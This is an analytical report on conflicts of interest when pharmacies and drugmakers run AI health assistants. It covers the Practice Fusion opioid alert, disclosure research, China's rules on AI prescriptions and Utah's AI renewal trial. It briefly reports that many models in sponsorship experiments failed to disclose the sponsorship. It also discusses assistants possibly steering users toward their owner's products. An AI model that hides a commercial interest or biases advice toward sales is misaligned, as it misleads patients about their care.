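JD Health's results announcement contains no commitment to keep Dr. Da Wei's advice separate from sales. Companies don't usually put such commitments in results announcements, so the omission is weak evidence that none exists.

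### Other platforms and how they earn

Athni describes three other large Chinese platforms. It also compares American assistants and finds that Amazon's is the closest equivalent. The owners of these services have different reasons to want a sale.

| Platform | What the AI does | How the user gets medicine | Main sources of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Health | Gives guidance on symptoms and helps manage medicines | Alibaba's own online shops and other merchants on its marketplace | Product sales, merchants' commissions, consultation fees |
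| Ping An Good Doctor | Handles the first contact and triage, then passes the patient to a human doctor | Delivery through the app | Insurance customers, employers, consultation fees |
| WeDoctor | Assists with consultations | Prescription services in the app | AI medical services, fixed payments from city governments |
| Amazon One Medical | Answers questions from the user's medical records and explains test results | Renewals through Amazon Pharmacy | Memberships, fees per visit, pharmacy sales |

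Alibaba Health is the company most similar to JD Health. It accounts for roughly 45% of China's online medicine sales by value and has more than 300 million active users a year. Since it earns a commission when another merchant makes the sale, it has less reason than an ordinary pharmacy to hide rival products. But it still earns nothing when a user decides to rest instead of buying medicine, and with nearly half the market, it would gain from almost any general increase in the amount of medicine people buy online.

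Ping An Good Doctor belongs to an insurance group. An insurer that pays for its customers' treatment saves money when they need less of it, so the parent company might prefer an assistant that is cautious about recommending treatment. But Good Doctor also charges for consultations and delivers medicines. It is hard to tell whether the group gains overall from more treatment or less without knowing which patients' drugs it pays for.

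Amazon's assistant can arrange renewals through the company's pharmacy. A renewal continues a treatment that a clinician has already chosen, so an assistant that only passed on renewals would have little opportunity to start unnecessary treatment. But Amazon can also earn from consultations. Its assistant books appointments with One Medical, which has more than 200 clinics, and connects users by message with One Medical clinicians for over 30 common conditions. A biased assistant could therefore send too many people to a clinician without mentioning a medicine, much as doctors who can no longer profit from the drugs they dispense may order more tests.

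Amazon markets the assistant as compliant with HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records. Privacy benefits patients but doesn't make the advice independent, since an assistant could keep a patient's records secure and still use them to recommend a needlessly expensive tablet. Several large technology firms have also signed voluntary pledges on safety and transparency with the agency that runs Medicare.

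Companies that sell prescription drugs, such as Hims & Hers, more often say that their clinicians guarantee independence. Lilly and Pfizer say much the same about the platforms that the senators investigated, and their claims can be partly checked against the figures for those platforms.

### Prescriptions through LillyDirect and PfizerForAll

A visitor to one of these platforms can read about the company's drugs and then follow a link to a clinician. In *Partnerships between Pharmaceutical and Telehealth Companies*, Fuse Brown, Wouters and Mehrotra write that PfizerForAll offers same-day appointments with the telehealth company UpScript for $35, along with coupons that reduce what eligible patients pay for Pfizer's drugs. LillyDirect offers home delivery of prescribed Lilly medicines.

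*Big Pharma's New Sales Scheme* (Durbin, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives the following figures, obtained from the companies. The figures cover July to December 2024 for LillyDirect and late August 2024 to early January 2025 for PfizerForAll.

| Route to the clinician | Patients who had a visit | Patients who received a prescription | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LillyDirect to Form Health (obesity) | 3,759 | 2,724 | 72% |
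| LillyDirect to 9amHealth (obesity and diabetes) | 620 | 512 | 83% |
| LillyDirect to Cove (migraine) | 15 | 15 | 100% |
| PfizerForAll to UpScript | 325 | 277 | 85% |

Some of the prescriptions may have been for drugs other than the sponsor's. Cove's 100% prescription rate, which the senators repeated in a later press release, is based on only 15 people. If the true rate were 85%, the chance that all 15 would get a prescription would be about 9%.

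Fuse Brown and colleagues cite a telehealth executive who said that more than 90% of eligible patients received the drug whose advertisement they had clicked on. If these patients really were eligible, many of the prescriptions may have been appropriate, although a cheaper drug might have worked equally well for some patients.

According to the senators' report, 39% of all 9amHealth patients who saw a provider received a prescription. Among those the drugmaker had sent through LillyDirect, the figure was 83%.

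Much of this gap probably comes from differences between the patients. People who arrive from a drugmaker's website usually want a drug, while 9amHealth's other patients may include many who already have a prescription from their own doctor. But only four of the company's providers saw patients under the Lilly contract, and they may have prescribed more readily than their colleagues. Researchers could separate these explanations by sending simulated patients with the same case to 9amHealth twice, once through LillyDirect and once directly, ideally to the same four providers both times.

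The figures on brands have a similar weakness. Lilly's products made up 66% of all prescriptions at Form Health. At 9amHealth, 18% of patients received a Lilly drug and 3% received another company's branded drug. Lilly makes one of the leading obesity drugs, so an independent obesity clinic would also prescribe a lot of it. Without such a clinic for comparison, nobody can say how much the contracts increased prescriptions of Lilly's drugs. At Cove, 31% of all patients received a drug from a different brand-name company, so the partnership did not limit Cove's clinicians to Lilly's drugs.

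### How the visits worked

Cove let patients choose a medicine before they consulted anyone, and did not offer live video appointments. Populus, another of Pfizer's partners, asked patients in its questionnaire which medicine interested them. When advertising for prescribers, UpScript said they could complete six to ten visits an hour, and defined a completed visit as an approval or denial of a prescription request.

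A clinician who receives a request for a particular drug has a narrower task than one who hears about a headache and has to decide what to do. The clinician can check fairly well from a questionnaire whether the drug is safe for the patient, but usually needs a longer conversation to notice that the patient would do better with a cheaper drug, or with none. Durbin and colleagues credit some of the companies with requiring records from the patient's own doctor or arranging laboratory tests.

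All the companies told the senators that the drugmakers paid no bonus per prescription and had not contracted for a set number of them. Pfizer also said it does not "otherwise financially incentivize any telehealth clinician" to make particular treatment decisions, according to The Spokesman-Review. Lilly's contracts with its three partners were worth $942,500 in total. Another company charged its clients, including Pfizer, between $510,000 and $2.45 million over the life of a contract.

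A flat fee removes the most obvious incentive to prescribe but leaves a weaker one. Lilly learned how many of the patients it sent received a prescription, and the contracts generally lasted three years, so a telehealth company that hoped to renew could reasonably worry if that number was low. Its clinicians might also know what the sponsor wanted. Populus told prescribers when a patient had come from the website for Pfizer's migraine drug Nurtec, and UpScript gave Pfizer the names of the clinicians who treated its patients. No evidence shows that any clinician prescribed differently as a result.

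LillyDirect's directory of doctors, which drew on the independent database HealthGrades, shows how a search tool can narrow a patient's options. When the senators' staff searched HealthGrades' own site for obesity doctors near the US Capitol, they found more than 500, but none of the ten that LillyDirect displayed. They concluded that Lilly was probably filtering or adjusting the results. In an earlier search, four of the six nearest obesity physicians on LillyDirect had received payments from Lilly. We would need to know how many of the unlisted doctors had also received payments to judge whether that was unusual.

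The senators concluded that the partnerships "appear intended to steer patients", which is an accusation, not a court's finding. Fuse Brown and two colleagues suspect that many such partnerships break the US law against kickbacks, but note that a flat-fee arrangement would break it only if someone proved an intent to reward referrals. One of the three had received consulting fees from a drug company for advice on such partnerships.

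### The missing comparison

Fuse Brown and colleagues write that no studies have evaluated the care patients receive through these partnerships. Studies of online prescribing in general have had mixed results. In one, clinicians at direct-to-consumer telehealth services prescribed antibiotics at higher rates than primary care clinicians who saw patients in person. In another, telehealth clinicians effectively screened out women for whom oral contraceptives would be unsafe. Neither result isolates the effect of owning the pharmacy or taking a drugmaker's money.

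The evidence gap is wider for AI assistants, since Wójcik and colleagues' literature search found no demonstration that they steer users toward their owners' products. Until someone tests a seller-owned adviser and an independent one on the same cases, any claim about whether these assistants overprescribe to benefit their owners rests on analogy.

### Practice Fusion's pain alert

Commercial influence on medical software is much better documented in the case of Practice Fusion, because prosecutors could read the emails. The San Francisco company gave doctors free software for keeping patients' records and earned its money from advertising and sponsorship. It had grown to roughly 30,000 practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020). Drug companies could pay for alerts that appeared while a doctor had a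 patient's record open and suggested something to check or do. These alerts were legal as long as they followed accepted medical guidelines.

In July 2016 Practice Fusion launched an alert about pain that Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, had paid for and helped to design. Most of the details come from the criminal charge, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Practice Fusion, Inc* (2020), which calls Purdue "Pharma Co. X". The details were never tested at trial, but Practice Fusion admitted the scheme.

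Purdue and Practice Fusion began talking in autumn 2013. They discussed using Practice Fusion's software to help doctors identify patients at risk of abusing opioids, then dropped the idea. By March 2015, doctors were prescribing lower doses of Purdue's leading opioid, and Practice Fusion offered an alert designed around the "brand objectives" of Purdue's three extended-release opioids, which release their dose slowly and carry a greater risk of overdose than short-acting ones. The objectives included reaching patients who had never taken an opioid.

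Practice Fusion's staff estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra revenue. They knew they should not sell an alert on this basis, so they presented the estimate in person. "We'll walk the client through the ROI [return on investment]," one employee wrote. Purdue's own forecasts were more cautious. It expected to get back $2 for every dollar spent, and later $1.31.

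Under a contract that took effect in March 2016, Purdue agreed to pay $959,700: $815,100 for work on the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past records. The money came in equal parts from the marketing budgets of the three opioid brands. The contract promised that the project would follow evidence-based guidelines and would not encourage the use of any Purdue product.

That same month, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors to prefer treatments other than opioids for chronic pain, and to start with short-acting opioids if they used any. People at both companies read the guideline while they were designing the alert and left out its recommendations. Purdue's director of electronic marketing, who was not a doctor, proposed a box for recording that the patient had started an extended-release opioid, hoping it would prompt the prescriber to reconsider the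 treatment. A physician at each company approved the final design.

### An alert that named no brand

The alert first prompted the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from zero to ten. If the patient had scored four or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, it then suggested a longer pain questionnaire. Finally, it prompted the doctor for a treatment plan and listed ten options in alphabetical order. Opioid therapy, "short-acting, long-acting/extended release", came seventh, after physical therapy and other non-drug treatments.

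A doctor could easily have mistaken this menu for neutral advice, because it named no brand, contained no false statement and included several good alternatives to opioids. The software was biased in how often it raised the subject of pain and in presenting the riskiest opioids and exercise as equal options, even for patients whose pain was not severe.

Purdue didn't need the alert to name its products because it had 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids, according to an internal Practice Fusion email. If doctors prescribed more of these drugs, most of the extra branded sales would go to Purdue. A pharmacy that dominates its market would similarly profit from an assistant that suggested medicine slightly too often, even if the assistant never favoured the pharmacy's own brand.

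### What happened to prescribing

The alert appeared more than 230 million times before the company removed it in spring 2019. Providers who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not, and prosecutors calculated that it led to tens of thousands of additional prescriptions. Bricker's *EHR vendor Practice Fusion agrees to $145 million settlement*, a law firm's note on the case, attributes that estimate to Practice Fusion's own analysis.

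"Tens of thousands" means fewer than 100,000, so the alert produced at most one extra prescription for every 2,300 times it appeared. Many of those times it was only a request for a pain score, so the rate must have been higher when doctors saw the menu of treatments. Even so, someone who tested the software on a few thousand simulated patients might easily have found no effect. The bias was too small to notice in any one practice, but it led to tens of thousands of dangerous prescriptions overall.

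Practice Fusion could measure the alert's effect because it had the records. In December 2016 it told Purdue that the alert had appeared during 21 million visits and that it saw a "general shift" from short-acting to extended-release opioids. Its data also showed that only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids reported less pain, the lowest figure of any treatment it compared. Patients in the worst pain probably received the strongest drugs, which would make the drugs look less effective than they were. Still, the result was a reason to check who was getting them, and Purdue did not. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered pausing the programme, but it continued unchanged.

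The companies then reported at a scientific meeting that the share of treatment plans listing opioid therapy had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. They did not say how many opioids doctors had actually prescribed, or that one aim of the alert was to increase prescriptions.

Doctors may have prescribed more opioids even though the share of treatment plans listing them fell, because doctors who received the alert recorded thousands more plans a month than those who did not. Hypothetically, if the number of plans rose from 1,000 to 5,000, the number listing opioids would have risen from 331 to 1,010 while their share fell by more than a third. A medicine seller could mislead in the same way by reporting that a smaller share of its assistant's conversations end with a drug, if the total number of conversations had grown faster than the number ending with one.

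### How investigators found out

Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper, traces how the case came to light back to Annette Monachelli, an innkeeper who died of a brain haemorrhage in 2013 after months of headaches. Her husband sued her doctor, who turned out to have ordered a brain scan in the clinic's record software, but nobody had carried it out. The clinic had federal liability protection, so a government lawyer, Owen Foster, had to defend it. He suspected the software, which came from a different company, eClinicalWorks.

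His investigation ended in a $155 million settlement with eClinicalWorks in May 2017. Prosecutors used what they learned from it to look at other makers of record software. They had begun investigating Practice Fusion in March 2017, at first over whether its product met federal standards. The alert stayed in use for another two years. Practice Fusion and Purdue had nothing to do with Monachelli's death, but Foster's team acknowledged that it might not have discovered their deal without the lawsuit.

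Neither newspaper reports that a doctor or patient raised the alarm. One dermatologist who had used Practice Fusion for five years told the Los Angeles Times that she could not remember seeing the alert. The evidence came mainly from emails and sales presentations, and some of it was nearly lost. VTDigger reported that a former employee named Mack admitted deleting hundreds of relevant files from a company laptop to obstruct the investigation.

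A seller that biased its own assistant would leave fewer traces. The crime in this case was a payment from one company to another in return for recommending drugs, and such a payment leaves a contract and invoices. A pharmacy that builds its own assistant doesn't have to pay another company to recommend its products, so investigators would have to rely on internal messages and records of how the pharmacy tested the assistant.

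### Admissions, allegations and penalties

In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. This included a criminal fine of $25.4 million and the forfeiture of nearly $1 million, roughly what Purdue had paid. The other $118.6 million settled civil claims, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* sets out. The company did not admit everything that the money covered:

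| Matter | Outcome | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion took money from Purdue for the pain alert | Fine and forfeiture, with prosecution deferred | Admitted by the company |
| Purdue conspired with Practice Fusion to pay kickbacks | Guilty plea in November 2020 | Admitted, and the court convicted Purdue |
| Practice Fusion made 13 similar deals for other alerts | Part of the civil settlement | Allegation, with no finding of liability |
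| Practice Fusion misrepresented its software to obtain certification | Part of the civil settlement | Allegation, with no finding of liability |

Purdue's chairman admitted in court that one purpose of the alert was to increase opioid sales and that the company knew the payment was illegal (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont, *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*). Purdue agreed to a criminal fine of $3.5 billion and a forfeiture of $2 billion, but these penalties also covered other crimes, including paying doctors to prescribe its opioids.

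If the allegations are true, the 13 other deals matter more than the opioid deal for judging how common such arrangements were, because they would mean that drug companies routinely sponsored biased alerts. The U.S. Department of Justice dates all the deals, including Purdue's, to between November 2013 and August 2017. It alleged that sponsors could choose the guidelines behind an alert, set the conditions that triggered it and sometimes draft its wording. Because the company settled, no court examined whether those alerts were medically sound.

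Practice Fusion also had to hire an independent organisation to review every sponsored alert before doctors saw it. Prosecutors alleged that the company had denied this organisation adequate access to information and witnesses, had not paid some of its expenses, and had failed to replace it after it resigned. Practice Fusion denied breaking the agreement. In March 2022 it settled the dispute by paying $200,000 and accepting eleven more weeks under the agreement, according to *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont, 2022).

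## Disclosure, human sign-off and liability

Governments can try to protect patients without changing who owns the assistant. They can make the seller disclose its interest to users, make it pay for injuries that bad advice causes, or require human sign-off, meaning that a licensed doctor or pharmacist must approve what the AI proposes. Any of these is easier for sellers to accept than having to stop either giving advice or selling medicine. Nobody seems to have measured how these rules affect seller-owned AI advisers, but researchers have studied disclosure by human advisers for two decades, and China has regulated online prescriptions for several years.

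### When a warning made the advice worse

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether people do better when they know about their adviser's conflict of interest. Cain's doctoral thesis of the same title describes the experiment in full. The 147 participants were students, paired as advisers and estimators. Advisers examined a jar of coins closely and suggested its value to an estimator, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. The researchers disclosed this conflict to some estimators and hid it from others.

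| Average per jar (true value $18.16) | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

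Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate about twice as much. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice somewhat more, but not enough to offset the added exaggeration, and their errors grew. Their earnings also fell, though the drop was of borderline statistical significance.

The jars were a flawed test because even advisers with no conflict guessed too low. Some exaggeration brought their advice closer to the truth, so discounting it could make estimates less accurate. A second experiment, with 261 people, used local houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers suggested about $204,000 when they had no conflict, $236,000 when they had a hidden one and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. Discounting the advice helped in this experiment, but *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less when they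 knew about the conflict.

Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount the advice, or because disclosure makes misleading someone feel fairer. The second explanation has better evidence. In one follow-up, people judged biased advice less unethical if a disclosure came first. In another, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group made it less biased.

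Disclosure can also pressure people to follow the advice. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two die rolls for prizes, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers won a prize only if the person they advised picked the worse roll. When these advisers recommended the worse roll, 52% of people complied without a disclosure and 81% with one. People who saw the disclosure trusted the advice less but felt more uncomfortable refusing it, because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt.

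*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) discusses three studies in which other researchers found that disclosure reduced bias. In one, people learned how good earlier advice had been and advisers could build a reputation. In another, people could punish bad advice, and the third gave advisers a professional norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments often made it obvious that an adviser was lying, whereas a biased doctor usually believes the advice and can defend it. Cain helped run the original experiments, so he is not neutral. But the objection is reasonable for medicines, because patients who can't tell whether they needed a tablet can't punish the adviser for recommending it.

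An AI assistant could avoid part of the problem. A company can show the notice on the user's screen without passing it to the model, so the model can't respond to it by exaggerating. Users may also find it less awkward to refuse software than to refuse a doctor, and the die-roll experiments found less compliance with bad advice when people chose in private. The company's staff might still feel freer to push sales once users "have been warned".

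Whether patients would pay attention to a disclosure is less clear. In an experiment that Cain describes, students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer that was far too high or too low. Telling them that the suggestion came from someone trying to mislead them had no significant effect on their answers. Warnings and labels also made no significant difference in Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment, which is the most direct evidence on AI.

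### Public registers of payments

Disclosure can also change what advisers do before they give advice. Doctors, for example, may refuse money that they would be embarrassed to see published. Massachusetts created a public database of drug companies' payments to doctors. Chao and Larkin (2022), in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, studied its effect on more than 2,700 doctors at the state's academic medical centres, comparing them with similar doctors in four other states. They estimate that the law led to 135,000 fewer prescriptions of marketed drugs, according to UCLA Anderson Review. That is a fall of about 4%, or some 50 prescriptions per doctor. Doctors who still accepted large amounts of free meals after the law did not respond to it.

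Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020) studied the same law in *Let the Sunshine In* and found that its effect varied greatly between groups of doctors. They compared Massachusetts with neighbouring New York and Connecticut, which had no such law, and also found that prescribing fell (University of Michigan, *Doctors write fewer prescriptions after sunshine laws reveal drug company payments*). But an earlier study by Pham-Kanter and colleagues found little or no effect (Medical Economics). It examined antidepressants and statins in Maine and West Virginia, which had passed disclosure laws in 2004 (American Medical News).

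A register would probably do less about a pharmacy's own markup, because a pharmacy can't give up its income from sales the way a doctor can turn down a free lunch, and people already know that pharmacies profit from what they sell. It would be more useful for payments from brands, especially at JD Health, which seems to earn most of its profit from merchants and advertisers. If the company had to publish what each brand paid, researchers could check whether its assistant recommends the brands that pay most.

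### What a notice should tell the patient

A line such as "we may earn money from products shown here" is accurate and nearly useless. Suppose the app recommends a $10 pack of heartburn tablets on which the pharmacy has a markup of $4. A better notice, beside the recommendation, would contain:

- the fact that the pharmacy owns the assistant, and earns about $4 if the patient buys this pack and nothing if the patient buys no medicine;
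- any payment from the manufacturer for promoting it;
- the price of the cheapest equivalent, including one that the pharmacy doesn't stock;
- what usually happens without medicine, and which symptoms need a doctor.

The last two items probably matter most, because a patient can act on them. Knowing about the $4 may make a patient suspicious, but it doesn't help them decide whether to take a tablet.

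The company should not rely on the model to deliver this notice, since many models in the flight experiments did not mention the sponsorship. An outside source may be best, because people in the die-roll experiments were far less likely to follow bad advice when the warning came privately from someone other than the adviser. They were also less likely to follow it when they had time to think before choosing. A pharmacy could therefore hold orders for non-urgent medicines until the next morning, although this would annoy customers who had already decided.

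A second opinion can also help, but Loewenstein and colleagues found that it worked only when people received both opinions at once and knew which adviser had the conflict, and when the conflicted advice was clearly biased. To meet these conditions, a pharmacy would have to display an unaffiliated assistant's answer next to its own, which few would do voluntarily. Even then, bias would rarely be clear when the choice was between two reasonable tablets.

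Disclosure leaves patients to correct for the bias, and those who know least about medicine are least able to do so. It may also persuade regulators that they have dealt with the conflict. Cain and Banker think this may be the most consequential drawback, because disclosure can then replace efforts to remove the conflict.

### China's ban on AI prescriptions

Human sign-off makes a professional responsible for correcting the AI's advice. China already required professional review of prescriptions in larger hospitals before the current wave of AI. The Chinese government's *医疗机构处方审核规范* (2018) makes the pharmacist primarily responsible for this review and allows software only to assist. The hospital may not charge for the medicine until the prescription has passed.

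Rules on online diagnosis followed in February 2022. 顾, 李 and 尤 (2022), in *解读《互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）》*, a law firm's commentary, explain the main clauses:

- *Article 13* requires doctors to provide the care themselves. The lawyers read this as covering every stage, including diagnosis, so software may not stand in for the doctor at any of them.
- *Article 18* limits online treatment to patients who can show an existing diagnosis.
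- *Article 21* forbids using AI to generate prescriptions automatically, and forbids supplying the medicine before the prescription exists. Companies had done both.
- *Article 24* forbids linking medical staff's personal income to income from medicines. Staff also may not tell patients where to buy medicines for personal gain.

Hunan province repeated the ban on AI-generated prescriptions in a notice dated 25 February 2025, according to Radio Free Asia's *Officials in China's Hunan ban online doctors from using AI prescriptions*. At the time, Chinese hospitals were rushing to adopt DeepSeek and other language models. The notice also required online providers to connect to the province's electronic prescription centre, which should make it harder to sell medicine using a fabricated prescription.

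China's drug regulator issued guidelines for online pharmacies on 25 May 2026. They require licensed pharmacists to review prescriptions and bar platforms from using AI to review, approve or renew them (Sixth Tone's *China Tightens Online Pharmacy Rules on AI Use and Prescriptions* (2026)). Platforms must also detect and block AI-written prescriptions. Cisema's *China Tightens Compliance Expectations for Online Prescription Drug Sales* (2026) lists restrictions on prize draws, buy-one-get-one offers, bundles and livestream promotions. Sellers may not show what a drug treats or how to take it until a pharmacist has reviewed the prescription.

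The guidelines are not formal law, but Sixth Tone reports that they make existing law easier to enforce. Compliance was incomplete at first. Caixin's *China Tightens Rules on Online Prescription Drug Sales* (2026) found that some platforms still displayed what prescription drugs were for.

These rules deal with prescriptions, so they do little about an assistant that suggests an antacid or a supplement anyone can buy. A user with a month of heartburn and no diagnosis couldn't lawfully get a prescription online, but could still buy tablets on the assistant's advice. Article 24 has a similar gap, because it stops a platform from paying its doctors according to drug sales but covers only staff. A company can train its assistant to increase purchases without paying anyone a commission.

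### Ninety-six seconds per prescription

The draft 2026 guidelines recommended that each reviewer handle at most 300 prescriptions a day. Caixin reports that the final version replaced this limit with a "reasonable range".

A pharmacist who does 300 reviews in an eight-hour day without breaks has 96 seconds for each, or 84 seconds if breaks and other work take up an hour. That might be enough time to check the dose and look for a clash with another medicine, particularly with software to help, but it is too little to call the patient, read a long history or find out whether smaller meals would have relieved the heartburn. The draft cap allowed pharmacists 37 or 38 reviews an hour, several times the pace that UpScript advertised to its prescribers, although a pharmacist has a narrower job.

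A platform that handled 100,000 prescriptions a day would need about 330 pharmacists on duty at the draft cap, or about 2,100 if each review took ten minutes. Thorough review is therefore expensive, and the company has to pay for it even though it loses a sale whenever a pharmacist refuses a prescription.

A fixed cap would also have had problems. A repeat prescription for a blood pressure drug may need less than a minute, while a first prescription for someone taking eight medicines may need far more than ten. Managers might also treat the maximum as a target. But an inspector can check a number much more easily than a "reasonable range". Cisema reports that pharmacies must employ enough pharmacists for their workload, but gives no ratio.

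### Reviewers who work for the seller

The pharmacists who review these prescriptions usually work for the company that wants to sell the medicine. A fixed salary removes the direct incentive to approve a sale, but a pharmacist who refuses many more prescriptions than their colleagues may still worry about their job. *“互联网+医疗健康”背景下零售药店执业药师审方的风险防范与对策*, a study of retail pharmacies that used 2021 regulatory data from Nanjing, describes review as vulnerable to pressure from both customers and business interests. It also found that nobody properly supervised prescriptions from online hospitals, and proposed shared regional review centres. These centres could protect pharmacists from pressure by a particular seller, provided that sellers did not control the centres.

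No one seems to have published a count of how often doctors or pharmacists overrule a medicine seller's AI. Such a count would also be hard to interpret. If reviewers reject 2% of the AI's proposals, the AI could be wrong 2% of the time and the reviewers catch every error, or it could be wrong 10% of the time and they catch one error in five.

Reviewers have some reason to agree with software even when they doubt it. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* describes an experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged doctors who had used AI to be less liable if they had accepted its advice. Errors can also be hard to spot. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* argues that clinicians under realistic working conditions are worse placed than developers to detect a fluent answer built on invented evidence.

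Human sign-off is better at preventing dangerous prescriptions than at preventing those that favour the seller, because the latter may contain no error. If the assistant proposes an expensive brand that suits the patient, the reviewer has no medical reason to reject it.

### Utah's trial of AI renewals

Utah is testing prescription renewals by AI, which China's guidelines forbid. In October 2025 the state signed an agreement that lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for a fixed list of medicines that a clinician has already prescribed. The list includes omeprazole, a common heartburn drug, but no controlled substances. The AI may not start a new treatment or change the dose.

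Human review shrinks as the trial proceeds. Doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctronic must report how often its AI and the doctors agree, which may produce some of the first figures on how often reviewers overrule such a system. But the reviewers work with Doctronic, so their agreement with the AI isn't independent evidence that the AI is right.

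Doctronic doesn't sell medicine, and the prescription goes to whichever pharmacy the patient chooses, so the company earns no markup. The agreement also bans using patients' data for advertising or other commercial purposes. Under its terms, patients pay nothing to open an account or to have their identity and old prescription checked, but no clause sets the price of a renewal or stops Doctronic from earning more when its AI approves more renewals.

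Doctronic could have a financial incentive to approve renewals or to refuse them. A fee for each approval would encourage it to approve them. But patients may have only a limited number of renewals before they must see a clinician, and Doctronic sells video visits for $39. The company must tell patients that they are dealing with an AI, how it will use their data and where to complain, but the required notice does not cover how it makes money.

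Some of the trial's measures of success also favour approval. They include the share of eligible requests the AI approves, the time a renewal takes and patients' satisfaction. Doctors assess whether renewals are clinically appropriate, but none of the listed benchmarks counts patients who could have stopped the medicine.

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern on 20 April 2026, and the state replied the next day (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The board wanted the trial suspended and complained that nobody had consulted it first. The state refused, pointing out that doctors were reviewing all renewals (KSL, *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*). The trial was still running in late June, according to Public Citizen (2026), which also wants it suspended. A Penn LDI commentary objects that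 companies define their own benchmarks and promise to study performance only after they have begun.

Doctronic argues that human sign-off often adds little. It notes in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, and that delays lead people to stop taking medicines they need. All but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county. If a doctor would have approved a renewal without reading it, an AI that asks about side effects could be an improvement. The argument is good for renewals, where a clinician has already chosen the treatment, but weaker for an assistant that proposes a first medicine from its owner's shop.

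The agreement also shows how human sign-off can become nominal. Utah's licensing division will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI handled, though injured patients keep their right to sue.

### Advice that injures someone

*Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) explains how American law treats such cases. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drugmaker normally has to warn the doctor about a drug's risks, and the doctor has to warn the patient. The doctrine may also protect the developer of an AI that advises doctors. When an AI advises patients directly, no doctor is there to pass on the warning, so the developer loses that protection. Courts have not decided what rule applies instead, but in May 2025 a federal court held that a chatbot can count as a product when someone sues over a defective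 design. That case, against Character Technologies, settled before an appeal.

Etkin and Joralemon don't discuss companies that both advise and sell, but their reasoning suggests that such companies are more exposed to liability. A drugmaker whose own assistant talks to patients can hardly claim that it relied on doctors to pass on its warnings. It could try to restore the protection by having a doctor review each case, however briefly. Human sign-off might then protect the company more than the patient. Stanford HAI notes that AI tools with a person in the loop may be more likely to make hospitals and practitioners liable. If the doctor is the seller's employee, the seller would generally be liable for the doctor's negligence, but a doctor working as a contractor may have to bear more of the liability alone.

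Malpractice law could also affect the patient's own doctor. Etkin and Joralemon argue that doctors may eventually have a duty to ask whether patients have taken advice from a chatbot. They cite a survey of 2,406 American adults in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those users had changed their medicines because of it. Asking would allow some patients to get a second opinion from someone with no stake in the sale, but it would also leave their doctors checking the advice of a seller's assistant without pay.

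Lawsuits work best when someone suffers a serious injury and can prove its cause, as with a missed heart attack. Unnecessary tablets rarely cause serious injury. If an adviser's bias sold an extra 5,000 $10 packs a day at a $4 markup, the seller would gain $20,000 a day, and no customer would have lost enough to hire a lawyer. In economic theory, too, liability prevents undertreatment but not overtreatment. Plaintiffs in a class action or a regulator could combine many small losses, but they would first have to show that the tablets were unnecessary.

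### Kickbacks and deception within one company

The US Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to pay for referrals of business that federal health programmes cover. It applied to Purdue's payment to Practice Fusion, but a pharmacy pays nobody when it sets up its own assistant to favour its own tablets. The statute also generally exempts what employers pay their genuine employees, and it doesn't apply to most medicines that patients buy with their own money. A manufacturer that paid a platform to recommend a drug covered by Medicare would be at greater legal risk.

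In January 2026 the inspector general of the US health department set out conditions under which manufacturers face less legal risk when they sell drugs directly to Medicare and Medicaid patients. According to *HHS outlines path for lower-cost drugs via direct sales* in Becker's Hospital Review, the conditions are that nobody bills the drug to a federal programme, markets it alongside other reimbursable products or ties it to future purchases. If an AI assistant on the site selling the drug also suggested a reimbursable drug, it could break one of these conditions. Shaw (2026) argues in *Legal uncertainty clouds direct-to-consumer drug program after OIG advisory and Senate scrutiny* that companies still face legal uncertainty.

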